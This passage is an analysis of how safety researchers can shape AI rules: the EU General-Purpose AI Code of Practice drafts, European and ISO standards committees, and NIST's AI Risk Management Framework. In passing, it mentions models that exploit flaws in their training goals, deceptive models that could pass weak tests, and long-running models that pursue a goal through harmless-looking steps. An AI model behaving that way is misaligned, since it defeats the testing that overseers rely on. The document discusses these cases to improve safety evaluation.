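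The third draft made the rule stricter. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the safeguards as a whole had become considerably weaker since the first draft, but welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exclude themselves from external assessment. Industry objected. Microsoft argued in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that Recital 114 lets a provider choose between internal and external testing, that few experts can assess such risks from outside, and that nobody yet has well-founded criteria for judging whether an external test is valid.

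Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage external assessment before release rather than require it, and only if the model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find a qualified assessor. The second draft had similar conditions, but either additional risks or missing expertise was enough to trigger the duty. Because Microsoft wanted all the conditions to hold at once, a company with a strong internal team would never have come under the clause, however novel its model. In May 2025, EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet service providers, published a joint industry statement that listed the "mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments" among requirements going beyond the AI Act.

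The industry groups did not get what they wanted. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final Code requires companies to have independent external evaluators, with two exemptions. One covers models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already gone through the process. The other covers companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early. This structure is close to that of the second draft. The rule is weaker than the broad promise of November 2024 seemed to be, though a promise of "sufficient" testing "as appropriate" might have required very little.

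Microsoft signed the Code anyway, so mandatory external evaluation was evidently not enough to keep the company out. The final text also kept harmful manipulation on the list of risks that every signatory must assess, though Microsoft had asked the chairs to remove it. These two cases are the best public evidence that the chairs could hold a position against a company whose signature they wanted.

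The law also left the question open enough for the drafters to decide. In December the chairs justified their conditional rule as consistent with their reading of Recital 114, which Microsoft later cited for the opposite conclusion. In practice the drafters chose between the two readings, and the AI Office and the AI Board accepted that choice when they found the Code adequate.

None of this shows which chair made the difference. In the second draft, external assessment belonged to the governance group, which Marietje Schaake chaired with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung as vice-chairs, but all 13 chairs jointly put their names to the drafts. One safety researcher may have saved the rule, or all nine people who wrote the chapter may have favoured it from the beginning, in which case it would have survived without any one of them. The AI Office may also have wanted it. The drafts don't show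 what the group would have decided with somebody else in a researcher's place, which is what a researcher invited to join needs to know.

### Numbers that lasted twelve weeks

Drafters can also put a lot of work into details that are later dropped. Capability elicitation means trying to draw out everything a model can do, for example by training it further, giving it tools or testing many prompts. If evaluators put little effort into this, a dangerous model can look harmless. The first draft called for a "best-in-class level" of elicitation without specifying how to measure it.

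In the second draft, the chairs proposed that, for the most severe risks, companies roughly match the effort they put into their leading research projects outside safety. The suggested target was 75% of the engineering hours spent on the largest such project, or 33% for lower risks. The draft included similar targets elsewhere, such as one for large companies to devote 10% of their research hours to exploratory safety research.

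Such targets could have changed how companies allocate their staff. They would also have been easy to game, since each company decides what counts as one project and whose hours belong to it. The chairs called the targets preliminary and invited comments. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they removed all the performance indicators, said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and told readers not to expect any indicators in the final version. techUK (2025), a British trade association, listed the removal among the major changes from the second draft.

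The targets had lasted twelve weeks. If a researcher spent the Christmas holidays working out whether 75% was the right figure, none of that work appeared in the final Code, although it may have helped the chairs see that fixed percentages were a bad idea.

### From 18 commitments to 12

The number of commitments in the Code also fell, from 21 in the second draft to 18 in the third and 12 in the final version. Of the 18 in the third draft, 16 applied only to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the final 12 by chapter, with one on transparency, one on copyright and ten on safety and security.

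Much of the one-third fall in the number of commitments came from rearranging the text, though critics who thought the Code was getting weaker could cite the fall as evidence. In the third draft, assessing risks throughout a model's life was a separate commitment. In the final text it is part of the first commitment, as a step in carrying out a company's safety framework. External evaluation moved from its own commitment to an appendix on how to run evaluations, where it is still required. Microsoft had asked the chairs to merge overlapping commitments, and they largely did. The merging may have done very little harm to safety.

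Some of the changes were substantive, such as those on whistleblowing. To distinguish these from superficial changes, a reader has to compare each duty across versions and check whether "will" has become "may", who decides whether an exception applies, and what the company has to write down.

### What ordinary participants could do

Most of the nearly 1,000 participants did not draft any of the code. They could send written comments through an online form and attend their working groups' meetings, where they might get a turn to speak. According to Peukert, the chairs interacted live with stakeholders other than providers in four plenary sessions, where only a few people could speak.

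The form limited each answer to 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words, as shown in the response to the first draft from ACT | The App Association (2024), a trade group for app developers. That is enough for a replacement sentence and a reason, but hardly enough to explain why a certain kind of test gives misleading results. According to the instructions in COMMUNIA's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a blank copy of the form, the final Code should reflect the submissions "as far as possible". Some submissions asked for mandatory external testing and others asked for none, so the Code could reflect them only to a limited extent.

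Comments changed the text, mostly by making it clearer. In their notes on the second draft, the chairs say that most changes to the section on collecting evidence came from requests to define terms such as "scientific rigour". In the first draft, they had asked what scientific rigour should mean in practice. In the second, they answered in several paragraphs that evaluations should use large enough samples, report statistical significance, check that test questions had not leaked into the training data, and give results that others could reproduce.

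Many safety researchers could have written most of that in an afternoon, and some may have done so. The time could be very well spent, because definitions of this kind determine whether a company can pass off a careless test as an evaluation. The open questions in the first draft were also a good guide to where a comment was most likely to influence the text, since they marked issues the chairs acknowledged they had not decided.

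Commenters also had some effect on substance. In the first draft, one provision covered only serious incidents, while the more detailed provision beneath it also covered near misses. The chairs noted the discrepancy in December and changed the text to encourage companies to report near misses. Whoever pointed out the inconsistency may have wanted that reporting to be required.

It is very hard for participants to know whether their own comment mattered, even when their suggestion appears in the next draft, because others may have made the same one. The App Association asked for ready-made documentation templates, and the third draft contained a form for companies to record the required information about their models. But the chairs had themselves asked in the first draft what a standard template might look like, and many other participants presumably wanted one too.

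The chairs were also free to meet any participant who asked. Peukert published a record of such meetings, Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*. A researcher with a specific proposal and the confidence to ask for half an hour could have more influence that way than through the form. Organisations with staff in Brussels were more likely to know that they could ask for a meeting and to have time for one.

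### The dispute over access

Besides the plenaries, providers had their own workshops with the chairs in every round. Other participants complained that this gave the companies being regulated a privileged position in writing the rules.

Peukert defends the arrangement on several grounds. Under the AI Act, providers may be invited "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support" the process. Only providers have to obey these parts of the Act, and only they can sign the Code. Peukert also argues that providers know best how their technology works and where its limits are, and that other stakeholders could always ask for a meeting.

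The argument about knowledge is strong. Drafters who want to regulate how a company tests its models need to hear from people who have done it. This is also the reason to have safety researchers among the drafters, since they can tell when a test that a company calls impossible is only expensive. The legal argument is weaker. It shows that the AI Office was allowed to give providers special access, not that doing so was wise. An invitation to request a meeting is also less useful than a scheduled workshop. The chairs seem to have seen the problem, because they planned extra workshops in the last round for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

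Large companies could also lobby national governments, and few safety researchers have anyone to do this for them. Microsoft sent its paper on the third draft of the Code to the German economy ministry on 8 April 2025. Germany has a seat on the AI Board, which had to judge whether the Code was adequate. The Bundestag's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German lobbying register, lists Microsoft's paper as one of seven on the AI Act that the company's German subsidiary reported sending to federal ministries between December 2024 and October 2025.

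On the other side, industry critics complained that the drafters had not listened to developers enough. Microsoft and EuroISPA complained more about the results than about the meetings, because companies had raised their objections and the requirements remained. Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, warned that overreach in the third draft could put companies that signed at a disadvantage.

Campaigners and politicians saw the same draft as a retreat. The CAIDP, an advocacy group that had taken part in three of the working groups, told the AI Office that the text had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Seven members of the European Parliament who had led its work on the Act wrote to the Commission in alarm. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes their objection that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had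 become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

Both sides had a reason to complain whatever the text contained, so their complaints do not prove that the chairs found the right balance. The final Code kept external evaluation, which industry had opposed. Under the Code, companies should also look for systemic risks beyond the main list, including risks to fundamental rights, which partly meets the members' objection. Lead members of the Parliament later called the result a compromise that "retains core protections". Special access did not let providers dictate the text, but it may have made them better than anyone else at getting the changes they cared about most. Two or three disputed clauses are not enough evidence to rule that out.

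### Whether a revision has begun

Researchers who missed the first round of drafting may be hoping for a second. When the Commission published the Code, the AI Office closed the working groups with a thank-you message, which CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that a revision had started or that the Office had chosen anyone to draft one. A review is due at least every two years, so the first should come by the summer of 2027, and preparations could begin before then.

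Current work on the Code focuses on how to interpret the existing text. In February 2026 the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce to help companies apply the Code consistently, as Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026) records. Providers again have a right to take part. At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, signatories and officials discussed how to carry out particular safety and copyright measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

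Outside experts can still influence this stage by writing interpretations of the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It analyses the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and sets out priorities for companies and a detailed checklist. If the AI Office comes to rely on such a checklist, the experts who wrote it will have settled questions that the chairs left open, without consulting a thousand participants or going through four rounds of comments.

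When the Code is revised, the AI Office may well appoint independent chairs again. Peukert notes that the Office kept essentially the same method for its next code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. In their closing statement, the chairs of the safety chapter also ask for independent experts to have a say in reviews, though they suggest that these need not be as thorough as the original nine-month process. The new drafters would start from a text that companies already follow. According to the third draft, signatories would have to sign any update, so a company that dislikes a stricter clause could decline to sign the new version. The chairs would again have to work out how much they could ask for.

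## What a researcher can change in a standards committee

The nine chairs who wrote the Code's safety chapter could agree on wording among themselves. An expert on a European standards committee has to persuade a working group, defend the wording through rounds of comments, and then wait for national standards bodies to vote on the whole document. There are also far more people to persuade. Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, counted about 200 experts working directly in the committee, from some 25 countries, and more than 1,000 at national level (*Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond*, 2026). One person can still change a text, but the best chance comes early, while the working group lacks usable wording.

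### How a sentence gets into a European standard

Suppose a researcher wants companies to run each safety test several times and report how much the results vary. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that the same model can give different outputs for the same input and settings. A single good result may therefore be luck.

The researcher first joins a national standards body, which can nominate them to one of JTC 21's five working groups. The groups cover strategy, operations, engineering, foundational and societal aspects, and cybersecurity, but their titles are a poor guide to which standards each one writes. For example, a sentence about repeated tests would fit best in the standard on accuracy and robustness, which belongs to the group on foundational and societal aspects rather than the engineering group.

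The subject also has to fall within the Commission's request, which names the legal provisions that need standards and sets target dates. JTC 21 writes other documents, such as guidance on training organisations in AI ethics, but following them gives a company no presumption of conformity.

Experts in the group then write a working draft. They choose their verbs carefully, because "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. They also label each clause as normative, meaning part of the rules, or informative, meaning there only to help the reader. A company's delegate who dislikes a requirement for repeated tests can make it optional by changing "shall" to "should" or by moving the sentence to an informative annex. The researcher can still point to the sentence in the published standard, but a company can ignore it and still claim to meet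 the standard.

Even if a researcher persuades the committee to include the clause on repeated tests, the clause can still lose most of its value in Annex Z, a table that links the standard's requirements to articles of the AI Act. If the drafters do not link the clause to an article, a company that follows the clause gets no legal credit for doing so.

A newcomer can still contribute most at the working draft stage. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), published to help more people take part, ends its entry on the datasets standard with a plea for more contributions. Commission officials told the committee in November 2025 that its delays came largely from a shortage of technical expertise. A working group short of experts may well accept a clear paragraph on repeated testing because nobody else has written one.

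Other experts and the national bodies then comment, and the group has to decide how to handle each comment. In late 2025 the experts on the risk management standard were working through more than 400 "reconsideration requests". At five minutes each, 400 requests would take more than 33 hours of meetings, and the committee's new calendar put strict time limits on this stage. A researcher who is absent when the clause comes up must rely on somebody else to defend it.

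The European Commission checks the drafts it has requested before they go out for public comment. It described its checklist in a reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Among other things, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices and the tests should be reproducible. Seven Commission officials also follow JTC 21 as observers, and the experts have good reason to listen to them because the Commission can refuse to cite the finished standard.

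A requirement to "repeat each test several times" would probably fail the checklist, since a company could stop at two. A single researcher can prevail over a larger group of delegates who want something looser by specifying how many repetitions are enough, explaining why, and citing the checklist. The checklist has worked against drafters before. When Commission officials reviewed the cybersecurity draft in 2025, they listed a series of necessary improvements, and the drafting team began rewriting the document.

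The checklist can also work against a safety researcher, because it calls for requirements on the product and its design, not on a company's competence or resources. A clause requiring qualified outsiders to run the tests, as the Code does for the most capable models, could face objections for that reason.

The public enquiry comes next. Anyone in a member country can comment on the draft through the national standards body, even without being a member. This is the easiest way for a researcher who cannot spare the time for a committee to take part, although some countries close their consultations before the overall deadline. But the enquiry comes after months of bargaining over the text, and a comment that reopens a settled compromise will annoy the people who have to deal with it.

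Finally, the national bodies hold a formal vote on the complete document. A researcher may have some influence on one country's vote, but a national body is unlikely to reject an entire standard over one sentence. If the vote succeeds and the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, a member state or the European Parliament can still object formally, but this too happens only after the standard is finished.

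### Taking the sentence to SC 42

The process at ISO and IEC looks much the same. Member countries comment and vote as the text moves from working draft to committee draft to draft international standard. One such ballot, on guidance for human oversight of AI systems, ran from late November 2025 to mid-February 2026.

SC 42 had 45 participating member countries and 25 observers when Roberts and Ziosi studied it, and each country has one vote in ISO and IEC. Some of their interviewees described multinationals placing experts on several national committees, as Microsoft did for its document format, which can give one company influence over several votes despite this rule. Countries in the Global South send smaller delegations and often abstain, which leaves more of the decision to the countries where such companies are active.

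The need for international agreement also limits what drafters can write. One interviewee gave the example of the four-fifths rule, an American test for discrimination in hiring. It treats a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. The interviewee said that a system built to a standard with that rule would be illegal to use in the UK. Drafters tend to avoid such conflicts by writing in more general terms. One ISO and IEC report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness.

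A clause on repeated tests would be easier to get adopted, since no country has a law against them. But even if a researcher gets it into an international standard, it may not reach the EU. JTC 21 can adopt SC 42's texts directly, and in late 2025 the two committees were relying on SC 42 to lead the standard on logging, the records an AI system keeps of its own operation. However, safety researchers have the most to contribute on risk management and trustworthiness. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 declined to develop standards on those two subjects jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context".

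Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, warn that universities, charities and small companies in Europe already struggle to be heard in JTC 21, and have even less influence when it directly adopts text from a worldwide committee. A researcher should find out which committee leads on a subject before joining either.

### Who takes part

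It is hard to establish who writes European AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, in *Bias baked in* (2025), argued that the technology industry dominates the process. Of the 143 members of JTC 21 the campaign group identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, or 55% in total (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*).

The Commission cites a very different result, based on a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. According to the Commission, the answers show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

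The two results cannot both be right if they describe the same people sorted into the same categories. The membership may have changed between the two counts, and a questionnaire only covers those who answer it. The label "independent" could also explain much of the gap. A self-employed consultant might choose that label, while Corporate Europe Observatory would count them under consultancies. The consultant may have a technology company as a client, and the campaign group has asked for consultants to disclose whom they represent. The Commission has no official figures that could resolve the discrepancy. The online platform where JTC 21 keeps its documents shows which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs them.

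A count of members would not show how much work each one does. The best evidence on that comes from Roberts and Ziosi's 50 interviews. They chose a varied group, including people who write standards, people in companies and governments who use them, and people in rival organisations such as business consortia. They wanted outsiders because standards-makers have an interest in more standards, and one interviewee said that some standards-makers see every problem as one for ISO to solve.

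The interviews, which centred on fairness, cannot show how common a problem is, but several interviewees gave similar accounts. Civil society groups, small companies and the Global South take part least, because participation requires too much time and money. People who do not know the procedure get sidelined in discussions. One interviewee contrasted people whom large technology companies pay very well to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who "struggle to put five hours a week in". This is one person's impression, and 80 hours is probably an exaggeration. If the true ratio is even half that, a company's expert puts in eight times as many hours as a civil society expert, and can be present whenever the committee discusses a disputed clause.

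The same interviews suggest that more volunteers might not solve the problem. Some participants complained that efforts to include more people had slowed the work. New members who could not attend regularly reopened questions on which the group had almost agreed, and some misunderstood the procedure. The committee's slides, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), list the large number of experts new to drafting among its difficulties. Even a brilliant safety researcher may add to these difficulties by attending only two meetings.

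Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from standards committees because they had no tradition of standards work and little reason to learn it. A safety researcher on these committees may spend more time arguing with established software companies than with the developers of the most capable models.

Groups with few members can still hold important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk management and quality management standards. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. These bodies get regular EU money for standards work of all kinds, on average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. Safety researchers have no comparable organisation with a guaranteed place and a budget. Roberts and Ziosi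 found few grants for academics who want to take part, and several of their interviewees asked for small, recurring grants.

### Confidential drafts and the Ombudsman's inquiry

JTC 21's working papers are confidential, which led Corporate Europe Observatory to complain to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission was letting private bodies write rules with legal effect behind closed doors. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents.

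The Commission replied in February 2026 that it does not hold information on the experts' affiliations. It argued that a court ruling giving the public access to finished harmonised standards does not extend to drafts and minutes, because a draft standard is not part of EU law until it is cited in the Official Journal. It added that releasing the drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In April the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not yet satisfied. In a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission has to demand more openness.

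The case ended on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration, because the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews what they produce. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to push those bodies towards more transparent procedures and suggested several ways to do so. The Ombudsman announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The drafts remain closed for now, though the Commission may act on the suggestions.

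This is a practical problem for safety researchers as well as a question of democratic principle. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, members should not share working documents outside the bodies that take part in the work. A specialist on the committee therefore cannot email a disputed clause to outside researchers and ask whether its test would catch a deceptive model. The specialist can describe the problem in general terms, or persuade the researchers to join the national committee, where they can read the draft, but either takes longer. This weakens the case for leaving standards to specialists with researchers on call, at least until the public enquiry.

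Confidentiality also makes it very difficult to measure anyone's influence. The Code's drafts were public, but outsiders can compare a standard's final text only with the enquiry draft, and most of the bargaining happens before the enquiry. Under the code of conduct, experts should not reveal who said what in a meeting without consent, unless it is in the official minutes. An outside funder therefore has no good way to check an expert's claim to have saved an important clause.

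### The AI Standards Lab and SaferAI

The clearest attempt by safety researchers to supply text to JTC 21 began in March 2023 as a pilot project at AI Safety Camp, where volunteers work in teams on safety research. The alignment researcher Koen Holtman led the project, which became the AI Standards Lab.

A research paper may take twenty pages to establish that models learn to exploit flaws in their training goals, but a standards working group needs a few lines that name the source of the risk, describe the harm and list what a company can do about it. Lab members reviewed the safety literature and rewrote the findings in that form as "risk checklists", using an internal style guide to make them read like a standard. They also planned to convert parts of an existing risk management profile for general-purpose AI, from a research centre at Berkeley, into contributions to JTC 21.

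In early 2024 the Lab sought two or three full-time analysts for 8 to 12 months, at $25 to $35 an hour. Candidates had to write well and know machine learning or safety engineering, but did not have to live in the EU. Good Ventures records a $200,000 grant to the Lab, recommended by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. At 40 hours a week, an analyst would cost about $52,000 to $73,000 a year before overheads, so the grant could pay for roughly three years of one person's work. That is cheap compared with what a large company would spend to keep even one senior expert on standards full time.

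*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis et al., 2024) is the fullest public result. It catalogues the risks of developing, training and deploying these systems, along with established and experimental measures against them. The Lab released it into the public domain so that anyone writing a standard could copy from it. This was sensible, because experts who contribute text to CEN and CENELEC assign the rights to exploit it to those organisations. A public-domain catalogue stays available to all drafters, including those who write codes and company policies.

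It is unclear how much of the Lab's text JTC 21 adopted, because the working papers are confidential. ETUC reported in December 2025 that the group writing the risk management standard had set some earlier contributions aside to finish sooner, and would use them in a separate risk catalogue from 2026. ETUC did not name the contributors. The description fits the Lab's checklists, but other members may have offered similar material. If the Lab's work was among the contributions set aside, it has been left out of the main standard but may still be used in the catalogue, which has less legal force.

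Someone could learn more by comparing the Lab's catalogue with the draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went to public enquiry in May 2026. Identical phrases would be good evidence of copying, but similar ideas would be much weaker evidence, since the Lab took those ideas from published research that everyone on the committee could read.

The Lab's aim also differed from the committee's task. The Lab wanted its EU contributions to address the safe development and deployment of frontier AI, while the Commission's request to JTC 21 concerns high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Frontier risks are relevant when a company builds a hiring tool on an advanced model, but most measures against them are for the model's developer to take. Hallensleben (2025) made the same distinction in a presentation to the committee's November meeting, which said that the committee's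 standards apply late in the chain from model to product and the Code of Practice applies early.

Representatives of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, attended JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen as members of national delegations, among about 200 registered participants. According to the OECD's profile page *James Gealy*, SaferAI's head of standardisation supports the work of both JTC 21 and SC 42, particularly the European risk management standard. Gealy previously spent fifteen years in the space industry, where people are used to writing requirements that others must verify. SaferAI can defend a clause for several years, which a short-term analyst cannot do, but the public record does not show which clauses it has secured.

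### The rush to finish, and the delay to the law

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025, but they missed that date. A new request in June 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, according to the committee's slides from September 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025, which is probably a mistake because it would have left only two months.

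In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The working groups would then see each draft "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. The boards also decided that a standard could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. In that case the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start immediately after the standard was published.

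CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary, and stress that the enquiry remains open to everyone. The Commission supported them, understandably given how often participants reopened old arguments. But the measures shift influence from most experts to a few. A researcher inside the small group would have a position close to that of a chair of the Code, while one outside it would get a nearly finished text and a last opportunity to comment. Someone who discovered during the enquiry that a test did not work could be told to wait for the second edition, while companies used the first to show that they complied with the law. The committee may not apply the rule so strictly, since Hallensleben's slides from January 2026 still include a stage for incorporating feedback from the enquiry.

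Roberts and Ziosi warn that faster procedures make it easier for companies to capture a standard, and that risk applies here too. Only people who were already active could join the drafting group, and company experts have the most time to be active. CEN and CENELEC's statement does not identify the members, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

One standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first in support of the AI Act. It sets out the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI needs, including governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it.

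The others were still in development that month. The drafts on risk management and cybersecurity had both reached public enquiry in May, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, lists a publication date of January 2027. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité gives a larger total for JTC 21, with 18 published standards and 35 in development. But that total includes technical reports and other documents with no special legal status, so only the harmonised standards are relevant to a researcher who wants legal effect.

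The 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and missing standards were one of the official reasons. It moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports.

This counts against Holtman's argument that the developer bears the consequences when a committee declines to agree on a test, because JTC 21 had no standards ready and the developers got more time. However, JTC 21 was late and had not declared anything unverifiable, so a committee that published a standard with a deliberate gap might get a different response. Companies would still ask for another postponement, and they now have a precedent.

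According to the Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models as of October 2026, so a researcher worried mainly about the most capable models has no harmonised standard to work on. They could join JTC 21 now to learn the procedure in case a request comes. This is reasonable if newcomers really need 18 months or more, as one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated, but the Commission has given no date for a decision and may never make the request.

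### Writing for models that do not exist yet

The first European standard under the AI Act, on quality management, took about as long as an ISO standard, which takes 18 to 36 months. JTC 21 had adopted the project by September 2024, and the Commission cited the finished standard just over two years later. Quality management was also one of the easier subjects, because the committee could draw on decades of practice in other industries. The risk management draft reached public enquiry three years after the Commission's original request.

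AI models change much faster than committees write standards. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, it would double five times during an 18-month project and ten times during a 36-month one. If models could manage one-hour tasks when a committee began work, they could manage 32-hour tasks by the end of the shorter project and tasks of about 1,000 hours by the end of the longer one.

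Those figures are illustrative, because the trend may not last and METR's tasks are mostly about software. A safety test does not necessarily go out of date each time the horizon doubles. But a test designed for a model that works for an hour may well miss what a model does in a week of unattended work, such as pursuing a goal across many small steps that each look harmless.

The mismatch is a good reason for a researcher to be selective about what to propose. A clause that names a particular benchmark and a pass mark could be useless by the time the committee votes. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that general standards define how to test and what evidence to keep, and leave the thresholds to documents for particular sectors. They would also define a reproducible test as one whose measured results stay stable under controlled changes, because many AI systems can't be expected to produce identical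 outputs. The researcher's sentence about repeating tests and reporting the variation fits that approach. It would apply to models from both 2024 and 2028, although someone would still have to work out which tests to repeat.

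## Researchers and national guidance on AI risk

A government agency can write guidance without winning a vote among national delegations or persuading companies to sign. Its staff write a draft, read the comments and decide what to keep. American researchers have mostly tried to persuade agency staff, while the British government has hired researchers as staff.

### One clause in NIST's framework

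In 2020 Congress directed NIST to write a risk management framework for AI, as *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recounts. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023, after 18 months of drafting. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (identify risks in context), measure (assess them) and manage (act on them). Each function contains numbered outcomes for an organisation to achieve, such as Measure 1.1. More than 240 organisations contributed, according to NIST's page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST calls the framework a "consensus resource", but the contributors did not vote on it.

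NIST also published the comments it received, so outsiders can compare them with the resulting framework, which they can't do with JTC 21's working drafts. A group of UC Berkeley researchers around Tony Barrett, whom Cihon had cited as an example of a specialist, commented at every stage. In a forum post from early 2022, Barrett called the framework and related standards "my main focus" and offered to talk to anyone else in AI safety who was preparing comments.

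The group began by asking NIST to consider global catastrophic risks, in *Responses to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021). NIST's concept paper later that year mentioned catastrophic risks to society and the need to align ever more powerful systems. The first full draft of the framework had no clear equivalent of that passage, and in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) asked NIST to restore it. They also praised NIST for asking whether an organisation should build a given system "at all", but wanted it to go further and encourage organisations to avoid systems that pose unacceptable risks.

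NIST went further in the second draft, writing that "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" when a system is already doing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, and should not resume until developers have reduced the danger enough. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) urged NIST to keep the clause and cited as precedent an older NIST guide to risk assessment, which has a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect". This was a shrewd argument because it let NIST keep the clause without appearing to do anything new. The final framework contains the clause with small changes in wording.

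The clause telling developers when to stop is striking for a US government document. The idea was already in NIST's first draft, before the Berkeley group asked for more, though the sequence suggests that the group had some influence. Others wanted something similar. GovAI, the Oxford centre that published Cihon's report, asked NIST to put more emphasis on low-probability, high-impact risks, "especially catastrophic risks to society". The clause is weaker than it sounds, because NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable and each developer decides for itself whether its model has reached the point where it should stop.

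A much smaller edit is better evidence of influence. In the second draft, NIST wanted companies to show that a "deployed product" was safe. The Berkeley group objected that this could imply safety testing can wait until after deployment, and suggested "the product to be deployed". The final framework refers to "the AI system to be deployed". Somebody else may have made the same objection, but the match is close, and the new wording is harder to read as permission to test only after release.

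NIST met about half of another request from the group. Its second draft had narrowed two outcomes, on measuring risks and responding to them, from all the risks a company had listed to "the most significant" ones, and the group wanted both to cover every listed risk. In the final version, Measure 1.1 covers all listed risks, starting with the most significant, and companies should document any they cannot or will not measure. The outcome on responses still covers only high-priority risks.

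### The Berkeley profile

The group also wrote its own guidance, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022). They assumed that NIST might not have the resources to write in detail about catastrophic risks, so they drafted text that it could use. They kept the pieces small and separable so that NIST could reject one and still use the others. They also wanted each piece to fit companies' existing risk management and to remain usable for ten years.

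In September 2022 the group suggested that NIST list this paper as a reference for two outcomes, on identifying a system's uses and its possible impacts. A February 2023 revision of the paper has a note for readers who come to it from those outcomes, which suggests that NIST had agreed. Such a listing lets official guidance refer readers to a researcher's full argument without NIST having to adopt any of it.

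Barrett and colleagues also recommended that NIST write a profile for increasingly general-purpose AI, which would apply the framework to that technology. NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024, though the spread of chatbots had by then given it enough reason to do so without the recommendation. The Berkeley group had already published its own profile in 2023. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is a revised version.

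The Berkeley profile is mainly for developers of the largest models, including models that a company uses only internally. At a minimum, developers should:

- check the main risks again at each decision on whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or deployment
- set thresholds for unacceptable risk, for which the profile quotes NIST's clause on ceasing development
- have people attack the model to find dangerous capabilities and weaknesses
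- keep track of important risks even if nobody can measure them yet

A developer that plans to let people download its model should first release it in stages, because the developer cannot shut down copies that others are running.

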